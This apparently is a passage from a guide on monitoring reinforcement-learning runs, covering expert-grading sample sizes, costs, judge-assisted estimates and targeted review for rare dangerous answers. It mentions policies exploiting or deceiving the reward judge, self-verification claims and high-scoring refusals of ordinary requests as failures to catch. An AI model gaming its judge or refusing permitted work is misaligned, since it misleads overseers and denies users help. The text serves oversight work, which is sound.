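With 100 grades in each check, the standard error of the difference between two checks is about 2.1 points. If quality had not changed, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so a measured fall of about 4 points is statistically significant. With 25 grades in each check, the fall would have to be about 8 points. The costs below assume grading at the lawyers' pace and a rate of $125 an hour.

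| Grades in each check | Cost of each check | Measured fall that stands out from chance | True fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $246 | 8.3 points | 11.9 points |
| 100 | $985 | 4.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | $3,940 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

The figures in the last column are larger because samples vary. If the true fall is exactly 4.2 points, about half of all samples will show a smaller fall, and the developer will miss it. Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many grades. Using the same tasks in both checks reduces the number of grades needed, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. If the two grades for a task have a correlation of 0.5, 100 grades in each check are enough to distinguish a measured fall of 2.9 points from chance.

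Ye and Benton's schedule of 100 grades every 50 steps would therefore detect a serious decline but could miss a slow one. A drop of 2 points between checks might never trigger an alarm, but over five intervals it would add up to 10 points. Comparing each check with the best earlier one, as well as with the previous one, reduces this risk. More comparisons also produce more false alarms, so when a result is borderline, it is sensible to buy another 100 grades before abandoning the run.

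Including some rollouts from the previous check, without telling the expert, can show whether she has become stricter. If she now gives those rollouts lower grades, part of the apparent decline comes from her stricter grading.

### Using the judge's scores to sharpen the estimate

The judge grades every rollout, and even a biased judge provides some information about the ones no expert has read. A prediction-powered estimate combines both sources:

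estimated expert average = judge's average over all rollouts + average of (expert's grade − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge's average score over 10,000 rollouts is 78. Experts grade a random 100 of them and give an average of 61, while the judge's average on the same 100 is 79. The experts' average is 18 points lower, so the estimated expert average for all 10,000 is 78 − 18 = 60. This is one point below the experts' average on the sample because the judge's average was one point higher on the sample than on the full set.

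The benefit is a smaller margin of error. If the experts' grades have a standard deviation of 15, the judge's scores have one of 12 and the correlation between them is 0.7, the differences have a standard deviation of

√(15² + 12² − 2 × 0.7 × 15 × 12) = 10.8

Adding the judge's scores to 100 expert grades lowers the standard error from 1.5 points to about 1.1. Experts working alone would need about 192 grades to be as precise, so the judge's scores save roughly $900 of expert time. A measured fall of 3 points between two such checks would be distinguishable from chance. Without the judge's scores, the fall would have to be 4.2 points.

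If the correlation were 0.3, the differences would have a standard deviation of 16.2, and the estimate would be less precise than the experts' average alone. With these figures, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 0.4. The correlation is likely to fall as the policy learns to exploit the judge, so the method may stop helping when the developer most needs a precise answer. The developer can calculate the correlation from each sample and use the experts' plain average if it is too low.

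The difference between the experts' and the judge's scores also has to be measured again at every check. Suppose experts averaged 66 and the judge 70 at the first check, a difference of −4. If the judge's new average is 78 and the new difference is −18, the corrected score is 60, a fall of 6 points. Applying the old correction would give 74, a false rise of 8.

### Rare and serious failures

A random sample measures the average well but can easily miss rare failures. Suppose one medical answer in 500 recommends a dangerous dose, so that 100,000 rollouts include about 200 such answers. A sample of 100 would contain none of them 82 per cent of the time. Even if each dangerous answer scored 60 points below a normal one, together they would lower the average by only 0.12 points, which no affordable check would detect.

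If experts grade a sample of 100 and find no such answers, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 per cent. They would need to grade about 1,500 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, at a cost of nearly $15,000.

Targeted review finds more failures for the same money by sending experts the rollouts most likely to contain them. Suppose 200 of 100,000 rollouts contain dangerous answers, and a filter selects 2,000 rollouts that include 160 of those 200. A random hundred from the filtered set would contain eight dangerous rollouts on average, compared with 0.2 in a random hundred from the full set.

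The 2026 experiments suggest where to look. Useful candidates include

- rollouts with the very highest rewards, since the policy that deceived the gold judge earned close to the maximum
- answers that have grown much longer, restart after a closing line, or claim to have checked themselves
- refusals of ordinary requests that still earn high scores
- criteria that the judge has recently begun to credit and stronger models reject
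- topics where a mistake would do the most harm, such as doses, emergencies and legal deadlines.

The filter can't rely entirely on language models, because a trick that fools the judge may fool them too. Simple rules based on length, topic or reward don't have this weakness. Experts can also write new prompts to provoke a particular failure, which helps when the situation is rare in the training data.

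Grades from targeted review shouldn't count toward the average. A developer with a budget of 150 grades could use 100 for the random sample and 50 for targeted review, and record the two separately. When an expert finds a dangerous answer during targeted review, they can write a criterion that penalizes it, and the developer can test that criterion on the dangerous answer and several harmless ones before training resumes.
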